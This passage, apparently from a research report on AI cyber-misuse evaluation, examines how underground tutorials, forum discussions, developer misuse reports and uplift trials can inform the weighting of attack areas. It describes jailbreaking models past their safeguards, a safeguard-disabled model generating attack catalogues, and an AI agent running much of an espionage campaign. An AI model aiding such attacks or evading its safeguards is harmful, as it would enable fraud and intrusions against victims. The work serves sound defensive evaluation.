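Imperva, another security company, surveyed a forum with about 250,000 members in 2011. About a quarter of the discussion was beginner hacking and tutorials, according to *Hackers Share Attack Techniques, Beginner Tutorials on Online Forum* (Rashid, 2011). Members discussed distributed denial of service (flooding a website with traffic until it stops working) more than any other attack type, in 22% of the discussions of attacks. SQL injection, an attack on the database behind a website, came second with 19%, and VentureBeat gives 16% for spam.

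Imperva counted keywords, so its figures measure what people mention rather than what they teach. The two news reports differ on what one of the percentages refers to. Rashid reports that 22% of "tutorial-style discussions" were about hacking tools, while VentureBeat gives 22% of discussions in general. Forum members also sold stolen card numbers, at about $2 for an American Visa card, but carding doesn't appear in the published ranking of attack types. Imperva called the survey a snapshot of one forum.

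In a later academic study, *DarkGram*, Saha Roy, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2024) collected posts from 339 channels that shared criminal material on Telegram, a messaging service where administrators can broadcast to subscribers through channels. The posts were collected between February and May 2024. Forty-two of the channels specialised in hacking resources. Two researchers read all 2,541 relevant posts from these 42 channels and found detailed, step-by-step instructions in 988 (39%).

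Most of the tutorials were videos. Of the 988 posts, 579 linked to YouTube, 135 had a video in the post itself, 201 combined text with images, and 73 used text alone. A researcher who collects only text would have little more than a caption for 72% of the tutorials.

The subjects differ from Radware's and included testing networks for weaknesses, remote-access malware, running botnets and cashing out cryptocurrency. Phishing campaigns and denial-of-service attacks together appeared in 15.9% of posts, impersonation and fake profiles in 13.5%, and bulk email in 7.2%. Teaching was a small part of what the 339 channels did. Channels that gave away stolen passwords and login data, which may make it unnecessary to learn how to steal them, published about 14 times as many posts as channels that shared hacking resources.

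These collections come from different platforms and use different categories, so they are weak evidence that offenders moved from denial of service in 2011 to carding in 2026. Radware's comparison between 2024 and 2026 is better evidence of change because both figures come from one collection.

### One template and 598 posts

The monthly number of tutorials in Radware's collection peaked at 712 in September 2025. About 598 of these (84%) came from a single template that someone posted across several forums. Those posts make up 6.7% of everything the company collected in more than three years.

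Suppose that the other 114 posts that month were all different guides and that 30 of them taught carding. (Both assumptions are invented for the example.) The share of carding then depends on what the template taught and on whether the researcher counts posts or guides:

| Method | If the template taught carding | If it taught something else |
|---|---|---|
| Count every post | 88% | 4% |
| Count each guide once | 27% | 26% |

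In the first row, carding either dominates the month or hardly appears, depending on how one repeated text is counted, while in the second row the counting makes almost no difference. Removing duplicates is therefore essential, but it requires a rule for what counts as the same guide. If whoever posts the template changes the target's name each time, a program that looks for identical text will keep all 598 copies as separate guides. A looser rule would merge them, but it might also merge guides that teach different things.

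Removing duplicates can also discard useful information, since a guide that hundreds of people share because it works would count the same as one that nobody opened. The loss is probably small in this collection, because Radware attributes 79% of the tutorials with ten or more reposts to a single account or to hidden premium members of a forum, so a few promoters did most of the heavy reposting. The other 21% may have spread because readers liked them.

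Even when each guide is counted only once, a few prolific writers can dominate the results. The top 1% of accounts made nearly a third of all postings, and the top 10% made more than half. If one person writes 40 different carding guides, removing duplicates leaves all 40 in the count, although they reflect one person's view of what is worth teaching. Counting the number of separate accounts that teach each subject would help, though one person can run several accounts.

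### Guides as advertisements and traps

Some reasons for writing guides have little to do with teaching. Radware's *From Hackers to Founders* (2026), a study of three forums, describes how offenders earn "community credit" by giving away tools and knowledge, then use it to sell specialised services. The company's tutorial research includes a case study of a "free" guide to cashing out that was used to find customers for paid criminal services. On Telegram, Saha Roy and colleagues found that nearly 12% of the posts about hacking resources were samples meant to sell the complete tools.

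Advertising affects which subjects appear in tutorials. Someone who sells stolen card data gains from every newcomer who thinks they know how to use it, so carding guides could multiply even if few readers succeed. Authors have less reason to write about subjects where they have nothing to sell. The rise in carding tutorials may therefore partly reflect a growing market for card data and related services. An evaluator would also want to know about that growth, but more tutorials do not necessarily mean that more people are able to commit card fraud.

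Radware believes, with moderate confidence, that some of the coordinated reposting of guides is automated and predatory, meant to turn novices into paying customers or to take their money and disappear. A guide can serve either purpose even if its instructions don't work. An evaluator who builds a task from one might ask a model to carry out a fraud that could never succeed, then treat the model's failure as reassuring.

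It isn't clear how many tutorials cheat their readers. Saha Roy and colleagues found that 28.1% of the links in the 339 Telegram channels they studied led to phishing sites, but channels devoted to hacking resources supplied only 87 of the 3,857 phishing links. Most came from channels for pirated software and media. The researchers suggest that people looking for hacking resources may be more careful. But a guide can also cheat its readers without a phishing link, for example by sending them to a seller who never delivers.

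### Beginners and language barriers

Anyone can join an open forum, and many who do are beginners. *From Hackers to Founders* estimates that about a third of visits to its three forums in January 2026 came from people aged 18 to 24. The busiest of the three had almost 2 million of the 2.5 million monthly visits, and Radware describes it as an entry-level forum that serves many gamers. (These figures come from Similarweb, a service that estimates web traffic from samples, so they are approximate.)

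Tutorial writers who want readers will write for beginners. A subject may therefore be common because it is easy to start with rather than useful to serious offenders. Denial of service may have topped Imperva's ranking partly for this reason, since Rashid notes that new attackers often tried it first, using simple point-and-click tools. This bias matters much more if the evaluation is meant to cover organised groups than if it is about novices, because the guides come from places where novices learn.

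Closed forums are harder to study. *Crime VIP* (Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2026) describes XIN, a dataset from a Russian-English forum that admits people only by invitation or for a fee. It contains about 1.3 million posts from February 2005 to August 2025, of which 72.4% are in Russian and 14.4% in English. Collecting the posts took more than five years. The researchers had only one account and had to copy the forum slowly enough to look like an ordinary reader, to avoid being banned by the administrators.

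Mischinger and colleagues argue that research on forums gives a biased picture because it has relied largely on open, English-language ones. A related study, *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums* (Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues, 2026), tests whether language makes a difference within one forum, XIN. The researchers took the titles and first posts of 156,348 threads and translated the Russian text into English. A program then grouped paragraphs with similar meanings into topics, separately for each language, and picked 20 keywords to represent each topic. The researchers scored how similar each Russian topic's keywords were to those of each English topic. They treated a topic as unique to its language if it scored below 0.2 against every topic in the other language.

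The researchers found that 306 of the 1,667 Russian topics, or 18%, had no English counterpart, and 127 of the 658 English topics, or 19%, had no Russian one. Some of these unmatched topics were lists of television series or bands. But the Russian-only topics also included instructions for getting past the password on a computer's startup software, discussions of physical locks, and advice on dealing with the Russian police. The researchers searched the English threads for the startup-software topic and found someone asking for help but no one providing it. At most 30% of the authors wrote in both languages.

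This evidence comes from one forum, and the counts depend on machine translation and on a threshold that the researchers set after checking 77 pairs of topics by hand. All of these people were members of the same website, so the gap between unconnected Russian and English forums could well be larger. DarkGram's channels were all in English, so a subject missing from them may be common elsewhere.

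### Skills that offenders keep or sell

An offender who can sell a skill has less reason to give it away. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (Moreno-Vera, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this from Hackforums, a large open forum. The study found 1,162 threads from December 2007 to October 2019 that mentioned a known software flaw by its official reference number. Only 33 of these, or about 3%, were on the board for hacking tutorials, while the boards for security testing, beginner hacking and website hacking each had more than 130.

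This doesn't prove that the tutorial writers were holding back, since the tutorials board may have been small and a guide can explain how to exploit a flaw without giving its number. Prices are more suggestive. The median price of a hacking tool in the open forums that Moreno-Vera and colleagues studied was $100, compared with $2,000 for an exploit in a closed Russian market. The researchers explain that users of the open forums often repackaged existing exploits or sold subscriptions, while the Russian market traded more mature exploits and admitted only people who were active in related communities.

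Other material on the same sites is restricted. When Saha Roy and colleagues read 2,000 posts from four forums, they found only 48 about hacking resources, partly because the forums kept many of these for members who had paid or earned enough reputation. XIN, already a closed forum, has a section open only to people whom other members vouch for, and researchers studying the forum couldn't collect it. Restricted courses can also leak, and Trend Micro's *Appendix Russian Speaking Underground* has a section on leaked guides and courses. A public collection could therefore include some private teaching.

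Offenders can also buy what they need instead of learning to make it. In 2010, the busiest sections of the XIN forum included those on malware and on security and hacking. By 2025, auctions had the most posts, and three of the next four sections were for buying and selling. Mischinger and colleagues interpret this as part of a wider change, in which offenders assemble attacks from parts that other people supply. Someone who rents malware doesn't need a guide to writing it, so a shortage of malware tutorials could mean that malware has become easier to get.

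### Guides that a model wrote

AI makes guides easier to produce. Two of Radware's three case studies involved using AI to write or repackage the material. In one, a forum member used a model with its safeguards disabled to generate a catalogue of 100 attack techniques, then hid parts of it from readers until they replied to the post. In another, an offender rewrote a Google engineer's published research and posted it under his own name to look like an expert.

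Neither guide shows that its author could carry out the attacks in it. If such guides become common, the number of tutorials will rise without offenders knowing any more, and the mix of subjects will shift towards whatever models write about most easily. Radware thinks AI partly explains the recent rise in supply, but its published figures don't separate AI-written guides from the rest. AI can also reword old guides, which makes duplicates harder to find.

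Good cash-out guides still seem to need a human expert. They depend on details of a particular website or app, such as the order and timing of the steps. Radware judged that AI could not supply these details during its study, which ended in April 2026, but expects the gap to narrow as AI agents for security testing improve.

If a model wrote the guide behind a task, the task partly measures whether a second model can reproduce the first one's output. The second model would probably do well, but its score would be weak evidence of whether it could help with the parts of an offence that people know only from experience. Evaluators can reduce this problem by looking for signs that someone has used a guide successfully, such as detailed questions from readers who got partway through, although promoters can fake those too.

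### What a tutorial count can estimate

Several of these biases come down to one problem, which is that offenders publish a larger fraction of what they know about some subjects than about others. Let *k* be the number of techniques that offenders know in an attack area and *p* the fraction of them that someone explains in a public guide. If each of these techniques gets one guide, the area's share of the tutorials is

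share = *k* × *p* / (the sum of *k* × *p* over all areas).

Suppose that offenders know 100 techniques for card fraud and 100 for exploiting new software flaws, but publish guides to half of the card fraud techniques and only 5% of the others. A researcher would find 50 guides to card fraud and 5 to exploiting flaws. Card fraud would make up 91% of the guides, even though offenders know as many techniques for exploiting flaws. A larger sample of published guides wouldn't correct this bias.

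Changes over time are more reliable, provided that offenders keep publishing the same fraction of what they know about each topic. In Radware's data, the share for carding and identity theft was 0.58 times that for search-engine and affiliate manipulation in 2024 and 2.9 times in 2026, about a fivefold increase in the ratio. If offenders had always published half of what they knew about the first topic and a tenth of what they knew about the second, those fractions would cancel out, and the fivefold increase would reflect a real change in what they knew.

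But the fractions probably did change. AI made some guides easier to write, and people who sell card data may have advertised more. *From Hackers to Founders* also describes offenders returning from Telegram to forums after September 2024, when Telegram announced that it would give users' details to the authorities in response to valid legal requests. A guide that had circulated on Telegram for years would look new when it reached a forum. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the number of new guides stayed low until mid-2025, well after the policy change.

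A tutorial count can indicate which subjects people teach publicly on the forums in the collection and, less reliably, how that mix is changing. It can't estimate how many attacks offenders attempt, because one guide may lead to a million phishing messages or to none. It doesn't measure harm either, since a guide to stealing game accounts counts as much as a guide to ransomware. And it reveals very little about the most skilled offenders, who have the least reason to explain their methods to strangers.

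Radware goes further and claims that the rate of new guides on a subject gives early warning of attacks. This is plausible, and *Crime VIP* cites research in which knowledge often appeared on forums before it reached security companies' reports, but that research covers forum discussions in general. Testing the claim for tutorials would mean counting the new guides on each subject and checking whether attacks of that kind later increased, including subjects where guides increased but attacks did not.

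When compiling a sampling frame, a subject's presence in the tutorials is much better evidence than its absence. If several independent authors teach a type of fraud, the evaluator has good reason to include it, even if CyBOK and ATT&CK omit it. An attack missing from the collected tutorials may be rare, too valuable to share, available to buy, or commonly taught in a language that the researchers didn't collect.

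## Records of how offenders use AI

Offenders discuss AI tools in forum threads, and AI developers publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. Both kinds of record deal directly with whether offenders use AI models and what they use them for. A count of tutorials can't show this, because a guide to carding, for instance, need not mention AI. Evaluators already draw on records of AI use. Google, for example, based a benchmark on a catalogue of about 12,000 instances of AI use in attacks.

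### AI in forum discussions

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They looked for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept 97,895 threads from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 10 December 2025. Some of these words are broad, so many of the threads probably had little to do with AI. As in the study of the XIN forum, a program sorted the text into topics. The researchers judged 11 of the 122 topics to be related to AI, and none of the 11 drew more than 100 threads in a month. But the program failed to assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads from six boards devoted to AI, so these counts miss many threads about AI.

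The researchers then read 3,203 threads themselves. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics. A language model supplied the other 2,603 by flagging threads about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain words and letting a model write it. About one in five of the flagged threads were irrelevant. More seriously, the flagged threads gave a misleading picture of the forums, because the researchers had asked the model to find only vibe coding. The random and topic samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common, which the researchers would have missed if they had relied on the model alone.

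AI mostly helped people who could already program. They used it for ordinary coding problems that they would otherwise have looked up, often in legitimate jobs or hobby projects. Beginners benefited less because they couldn't tell which part of the code was wrong, and ready-made criminal scripts were easier to use. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new software flaw.

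Products advertised as criminal AI, such as WormGPT, attracted much interest but almost no reports of success. People claiming to be the developers of one product conceded that anyone could get the same results by jailbreaking ChatGPT (wording requests so that the model ignores its safeguards). After late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. The researchers, who are sceptical of many claims about AI, consider this compelling evidence that safeguards hinder beginners.

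Most of the businesses that did adopt AI had already relied on automation for years. They included search-engine manipulation, social media bots, romance scams and simulated sexual chats. Some people filled websites with generated text to earn advertising money, and others sold generated e-books, often earning a few hundred dollars a week. One seller offered fake nude images of real women for $1 each. Much of this still took manual work, because platforms remove accounts and pages that look automated. Some forum members argued that chatbots had made conversation with a real person more valuable, because customers and victims had become suspicious.

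Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of AI agents (models connected to software that lets them take actions) running the daily work of a criminal business, such as managing a botnet or cashing out. They accept that people with a profitable method may keep quiet about it, but argue that sellers would want to advertise real gains, and that where AI did change a business, forum users discussed it at length. This argument is good for tools sold on forums but weaker for a group that uses AI in its own attacks and has nothing to sell.

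### A smaller study of more exclusive forums

For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) searched threads collected by the security company Flare for discussions of AI and its malicious uses. The search returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. The researchers kept 163 of them, with 2,264 messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums. About 45% of the 163 threads came from XSS and Exploit.in, which the researchers count among the elite forums.

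Misuse of mainstream models made up 24.4% of the theme labels given to the threads, the market for criminal AI tools 22.8%, doubts and worries about AI 17.6%, and new criminal uses 15.2%. Curiosity and learning accounted for the rest. Evaluators can't use these percentages to weight attack areas, because a thread about jailbreaking may concern phishing, malware or no particular type of attack.

The two studies agree on several points. Dupont and colleagues also found that experienced offenders dismissed many criminal AI products as scams or as jailbroken versions of ordinary models. Of the 27 such products mentioned in the threads, only six came up more than twice. Offenders saw more promise in using AI for fraud and social engineering (deceiving people into giving access or money) than for writing malware. The researchers concluded that criminal use of AI was still at an experimental stage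 in mid-2025.

The studies differ most on automation. Dupont and colleagues found advertisements for systems that phone victims and talk to them in a synthetic voice, and programmers offering to build custom AI tools for criminal projects. Offenders also discussed agents that could negotiate unsupervised with ransomware victims. In March 2025, Exploit.in opened a section for AI at its members' request. An advertisement doesn't prove that the product works, but these threads show that sellers expect a market, whereas Hughes and colleagues found little sign of one.

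The choice of forums probably explains part of the difference. Dupont and colleagues rated 31.9% of their conversations as highly expert, while Hughes and colleagues describe the forums they studied as low-level. The searches also differed, with one targeting malicious uses specifically and the other starting from any mention of AI. Dupont and colleagues also removed threads about generating pornography or intimate images without consent, which they acknowledged as harmful but considered peripheral to their question. Their results therefore can't show how common this area is.

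### Attack areas in developers' reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published counts for individual attack areas. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 of its tactics and 482 of its techniques and sub-techniques.

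| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or weakening defences (the whole tactic) | 84.4% |
| Developing attack capabilities | 69.0% |
| Developing malware (part of the row above) | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement (moving to other machines) | 6.5% |

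Malware development appears in two-thirds of these accounts, though Hughes and colleagues found it to be marginal on the forums. Much of the difference may come from how Anthropic chose the accounts. All of them had broken the company's rules on cyber misuse, and the analysts kept only those with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. Someone who used Claude only to write to romance-scam victims would probably have been left out. So the table shows which activities are common among people doing roughly what ATT&CK describes, but it can't show whether malware is more common than fraud.

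How common an attack area appears also depends on whether one counts accounts or observations. Lateral movement appears in 54 accounts, or 6.5%, but makes up only 0.7% of the observations. An evaluator who weighted areas by their share of observations instead of accounts would give lateral movement about a ninth as much weight.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Accounts with lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. A rare activity can therefore deserve more attention than a common one. However, part of this link may result from how the score is calculated, since it includes the model's contribution to the harm.

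The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The analysts cite more users asking for help inside networks they had already entered, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's output). The cyber cases include Russian espionage against Ukrainian and European targets, data theft and extortion by suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, and a lone hacktivist's campaign against European political organisations. Anthropic chose the cases because they were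 novel and notable, and says they aren't typical.

OpenAI also publishes selected cases. The contents page of its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) lists three entries on scams, one on "virtual targeting" and four on covert influence operations. None is labelled "cyber operation". OpenAI had used that label in October 2025 for *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case of Russian-speaking criminals developing malware, and for another case in which Chinese-language accounts sought help with phishing and scripting. The label's absence four months later is more likely to reflect which cases OpenAI wanted to describe than an end to cyber misuse.

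Google's analysts have a wider range of sources. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers became more productive in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development in late 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* adds that state-backed groups used AI to research publicly known software flaws and for work after a break-in. The May edition of the tracker draws on break-ins that Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigated, as well as on misuse of Google's Gemini models. Investigating a break-in can reveal an attack that used another developer's model, although the evidence left on the victim's network may not show that the attacker used AI.

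### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Guru and colleagues, the group broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. The group built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that could carry out many stages of an attack without a person directing each step. The agent gathered information about targets, broke into networks, moved between machines and decided which data to take.

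The GTG-1002 campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, but it didn't stand out by the number of ATT&CK techniques it used. It used 30 techniques from 13 tactics; the median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 differed from the others in how it joined the techniques together, and ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack. Tests of single techniques could miss this ability.

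A reader of the forum studies would not have predicted the campaign. Dupont and colleagues' data end in July 2025, when the offenders they studied had more hope for AI in fraud than in technical attacks. Hughes and colleagues collected data until after Anthropic's announcement and still found almost no discussion of agents running criminal operations. Both results are to be expected, because a state-backed group doesn't need customers or a reputation on a forum and has good reasons to keep its methods secret.

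It is less certain how much AI helped the group. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal suggesting that such uses fail often, and Dupont and colleagues note that false statements by the model made the attackers less effective. But the group did get into some of its targets, and by September 2026 Anthropic had found that attackers of every class it investigated, including lone individuals, had since adopted the same approach.

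### Who and what the records miss

A developer sees only how people use its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different models at different points in an operation. If someone plans an attack with one company's model and writes the code with another's, each company sees only part of the attack, and that part may look harmless.

Developers must also recognise misuse before they can record it. Suppose that 1,000 people use a model to write malware and another 1,000 use it to write romance-scam messages. If the developer detects 40% of the malware writers but only 4% of the scammers, because scam messages look like ordinary love letters, it will find 400 malware accounts and 40 scam accounts. Malware will appear ten times as common, even though the two groups are the same size. If the developer gets better at detecting scams the following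 year, its figures will show an increase in scams even if the number of scammers has not changed.

Some offenders use other people's accounts. In Dupont and colleagues' sample, a seller offered Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each. Anthropic describes a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Such activity at first appears in the developer's logs under the legitimate customer's name, so it may be hard to distinguish from that customer's normal use.

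People can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, which leaves the developer with no record of what they do. Dupont and colleagues found that offenders valued this privacy and the looser restrictions, although many considered the models much less capable than commercial ones. Developers' reports will therefore tend to miss the offenders who are most careful to avoid getting caught. A careful offender might also use a private model for the incriminating work and a commercial one for routine programming, so the commercial developer would see only the routine part.

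Forums can reveal some of this private use, but they only show what people say about it, and people may exaggerate their success or hide a method that works. Dupont and colleagues add that an unknown number of posts come from security analysts posing as offenders. Occasionally the two kinds of record overlap. In its October 2025 malware case, OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminals partly because they had posted evidence of their work on Telegram.

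Safeguards affect the records too. If a model refuses most requests for a certain kind of help, offenders may stop asking, and the developer will find few cases. A low count could mean that the safeguards work, that offenders have no interest, or that they have moved to another model. To investigate this for fake nude images, Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for them. A rising price might indicate that safeguards have made the images harder to produce.

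### Why use trails capability

Even a complete record of misuse would lag behind what models can do. After a model gains a new ability, offenders have to get access to the model, discover the ability and find a way to profit from it. Then somebody has to catch them and publish the case. Hughes and colleagues expect adoption to be slow in the criminal underground, where new ventures have no outside investors and cheap scripts already automate much of the work. Publication adds more delay. Dupont and colleagues' paper appeared in February 2026, more than six months after their data ended.

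An attack area with no recorded cases of AI use can gain them within months, as vulnerability discovery did. Hughes and colleagues found no credible case of offenders using AI for this in forum threads up to December 2025. In May 2026, Google reported that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first. In September, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking espionage group, two of whose members were undergraduates, that had Claude search for flaws around the clock. One part of this work produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in network equipment in one month.

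These cases are consistent with what Hughes and colleagues expected from their study of the underground, which was that new techniques would come from better-funded organisations. But an evaluator who weighted attack areas by the forum record in December 2025 would have given vulnerability discovery zero weight.

A larger sample would not have solved the problem. If none of *n* randomly chosen cases involves an attack area, the area's true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 832 accounts, that limit is 0.36%, which is optimistic because Anthropic's accounts are not a random sample. But the limit applies only to the period and models in the sample. If a task was too hard for those models, its absence from the record is almost no evidence of how often offenders will attempt it with a model that can do it.

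The record is least informative about the most capable models. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit software flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers, but their 832 accounts show how people misused generally available models. In September, Anthropic reported no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of distillation. Offenders may have been unable to get access, the safeguards may have stopped them, or Anthropic may have failed to detect them. The number of reported cases doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which imply different risks from releasing such a model more widely.

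## Uplift and how it is measured

A record of misuse shows that an offender used a model, but not what the same offender would have achieved without it. Anthropic's analysts found malware development in two-thirds of the accounts they studied, and some of those people could presumably have written the malware themselves. Uplift is the difference the model made. For a given attacker, task and amount of time, let *p*₀ be the chance of success without the model and *p*₁ the chance with it. Then

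uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

In the baseline, *p*₀, the attacker still has everything else available, including search engines, ready-made tools, criminal tutorials and paid services.

Measured uplift can depend heavily on the time allowed. In an invented example, a beginner with eight hours to break into a practice server succeeds 5% of the time alone and 45% of the time with a model, an uplift of 40 percentage points. After six months of study, the same person might succeed 80% of the time alone and 85% with the model, an uplift of only 5 points. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which uses an example from biology, accounts for this by treating the chance of success as a function of the time an attacker invests. It combines that function with an estimate of how long attackers actually spend, and defines uplift as the difference in risk with and without the AI assistant.

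The baseline also depends on which other models are available. If novices complete a task 5% of the time using the internet, 60% with a model they can already download and 90% with a new model, AI in general gives them 85 percentage points of uplift, but the new model adds only 30. A developer deciding whether to release the new model needs the smaller figure, because novices can already get the other 55 points from the existing model. Both trials with human participants described below compare AI users with people who have no AI.

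*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ratio instead, dividing performance with the model by performance without it. A ratio has no units, so evaluators can use it to compare tasks with different scoring systems. But it can rank tasks differently than a difference does. A rise from 1% to 5% is a ratio of 5 and a difference of 4 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 90% is a ratio of 1.8 and a difference of 40 percentage points. If 1,000 people attempt each task, the first rise produces 40 extra successes and the second produces 400.

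The ratio is infinite when somebody succeeds with the model and nobody succeeds without it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made somebody newly capable of harm, but a small trial can produce an infinite ratio by chance. If novices' true unaided success rate is 5%, a control group of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no successes, and a single success with the model would then make the ratio infinite.

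Developers have begun to include uplift in their safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one framework whose cyber threshold is "material uplift" for a moderately skilled person who wants to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The paper criticizes the framework for not defining how much uplift is material. Without that definition, a developer who measured a gain of 18 points couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

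### Enabling, multiplying or replacing the attacker

The formula works best for an attack that the attacker couldn't carry out without the model. The baseline is then close to zero, and nearly every success with the model counts as uplift.

Measuring uplift as the change in success rate per attempt can miss the effect of a model that makes attacks cheaper or more numerous. A scammer who writes 100 messages a day and fools 1% of the recipients gets one victim a day. If a model writes 1,000 equally convincing messages a day, the uplift per message is zero, but the scammer now gets ten victims a day. Evaluators can capture this by fixing the attacker's time or budget and comparing the number of successes with and without the model.

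A model may also carry out the attack by itself, while a person supplies only the target and the goal. The person's skill then matters much less, so *p*₁ is similar for everyone and the people with the lowest baseline gain the most. To detect this, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people without AI, people with AI, and the AI alone. If people with AI do no better than the AI alone, they may just be passing on its work.

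People using a model can also do worse than the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, but that the models alone often outperformed the novices using them. A trial with human participants can therefore understate what someone could achieve by letting the model work alone.

### Ceilings and floors

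A model can score highly on a test and still provide little uplift. If existing guides and tools already give an attacker a 90% chance of success, even a perfect model can add only 10 percentage points, a limit known as a ceiling effect. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the attacker gets the model's full benefit.

| Task | Without the model (*p*₀) | With the model (*p*₁) | Uplift |
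|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented task with free tools | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Task that stops most novices | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Task too hard for anyone tested | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An evaluator who looked only at the model's results would worry most about the first task, although the second has five times the uplift.

The third task shows a floor effect. Nobody in either group completes it, so the measured uplift is zero even if the model helped people finish most of the steps. Scoring each step separately would reveal that progress, but a person who gets further into an attack and still fails has not necessarily done more harm.

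The assumption behind the table often fails too. People ask poor questions, believe wrong answers or give up after a refusal, so *p*₁ can be well below the model's own score. It can even be lower than *p*₀ if the model leads a person to try an approach that doesn't work.

### RAND's trial with human participants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to measure uplift among attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the participants could use AI, and the rest formed a control group without it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be keener or more skilled than people who don't.

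The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots and so had to carry out the steps themselves.

RAND used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The challenges involved network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains of different difficulty, each covering an attack from beginning to end.

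Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so their results mostly show a floor effect. The table gives results by skill level for the easiest chain and for speed.

| Difference with AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest chain | 18 points higher | 5 points higher |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

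Aguirre and colleagues call their uplift estimates for completing whole chains "generally statistically insignificant". They describe the evidence that novices gained more as limited.

A rough calculation shows how an 18-point gain can be insignificant. If 157 people were split evenly between two skill levels and two groups, there would be about 39 in each combination. If around half of them completed the chain, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.25/39 + 0.25/39), or about 11 points. The 95% margin would be 22 points either way, so the true gain could be anything from −4 to 40 points. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain because it combines the errors of four groups. Its margin would be about 31 points on the same assumptions.

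The trial therefore leaves open whether the models helped novices complete an attack. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety research, missing a real effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Detecting a rise from 10% to 28%, for example, would take about 117 novices in each group, or 234 in all. They also advise researchers not to report a statistically insignificant result as reassuring unless they can show that the effect lies within limits set in advance. An interval that reaches 40 points would be very unlikely to fall within such limits.

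The speed results are also statistically insignificant, and they include only people who finished. Random assignment makes the original groups comparable, but not the finishers. If AI helped some slow participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would bias the speed comparison against AI.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seemed to give people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them with every task. This fits the complaints from readers of the tutorial that Flare analysed, who had finished hacking courses but still couldn't get started. But an attacker who starts faster will still fail if a later stage is too hard, which is partly why RAND recommends focusing future measurements on bottlenecks.

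Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on, and the same models might have helped more without them.

Every challenge involved technical work on a vulnerable system that nobody was defending. The trial therefore provides no evidence about phishing, romance scams or card fraud, or about whether AI helps an intruder avoid a security team.

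### The same challenges with AI agents

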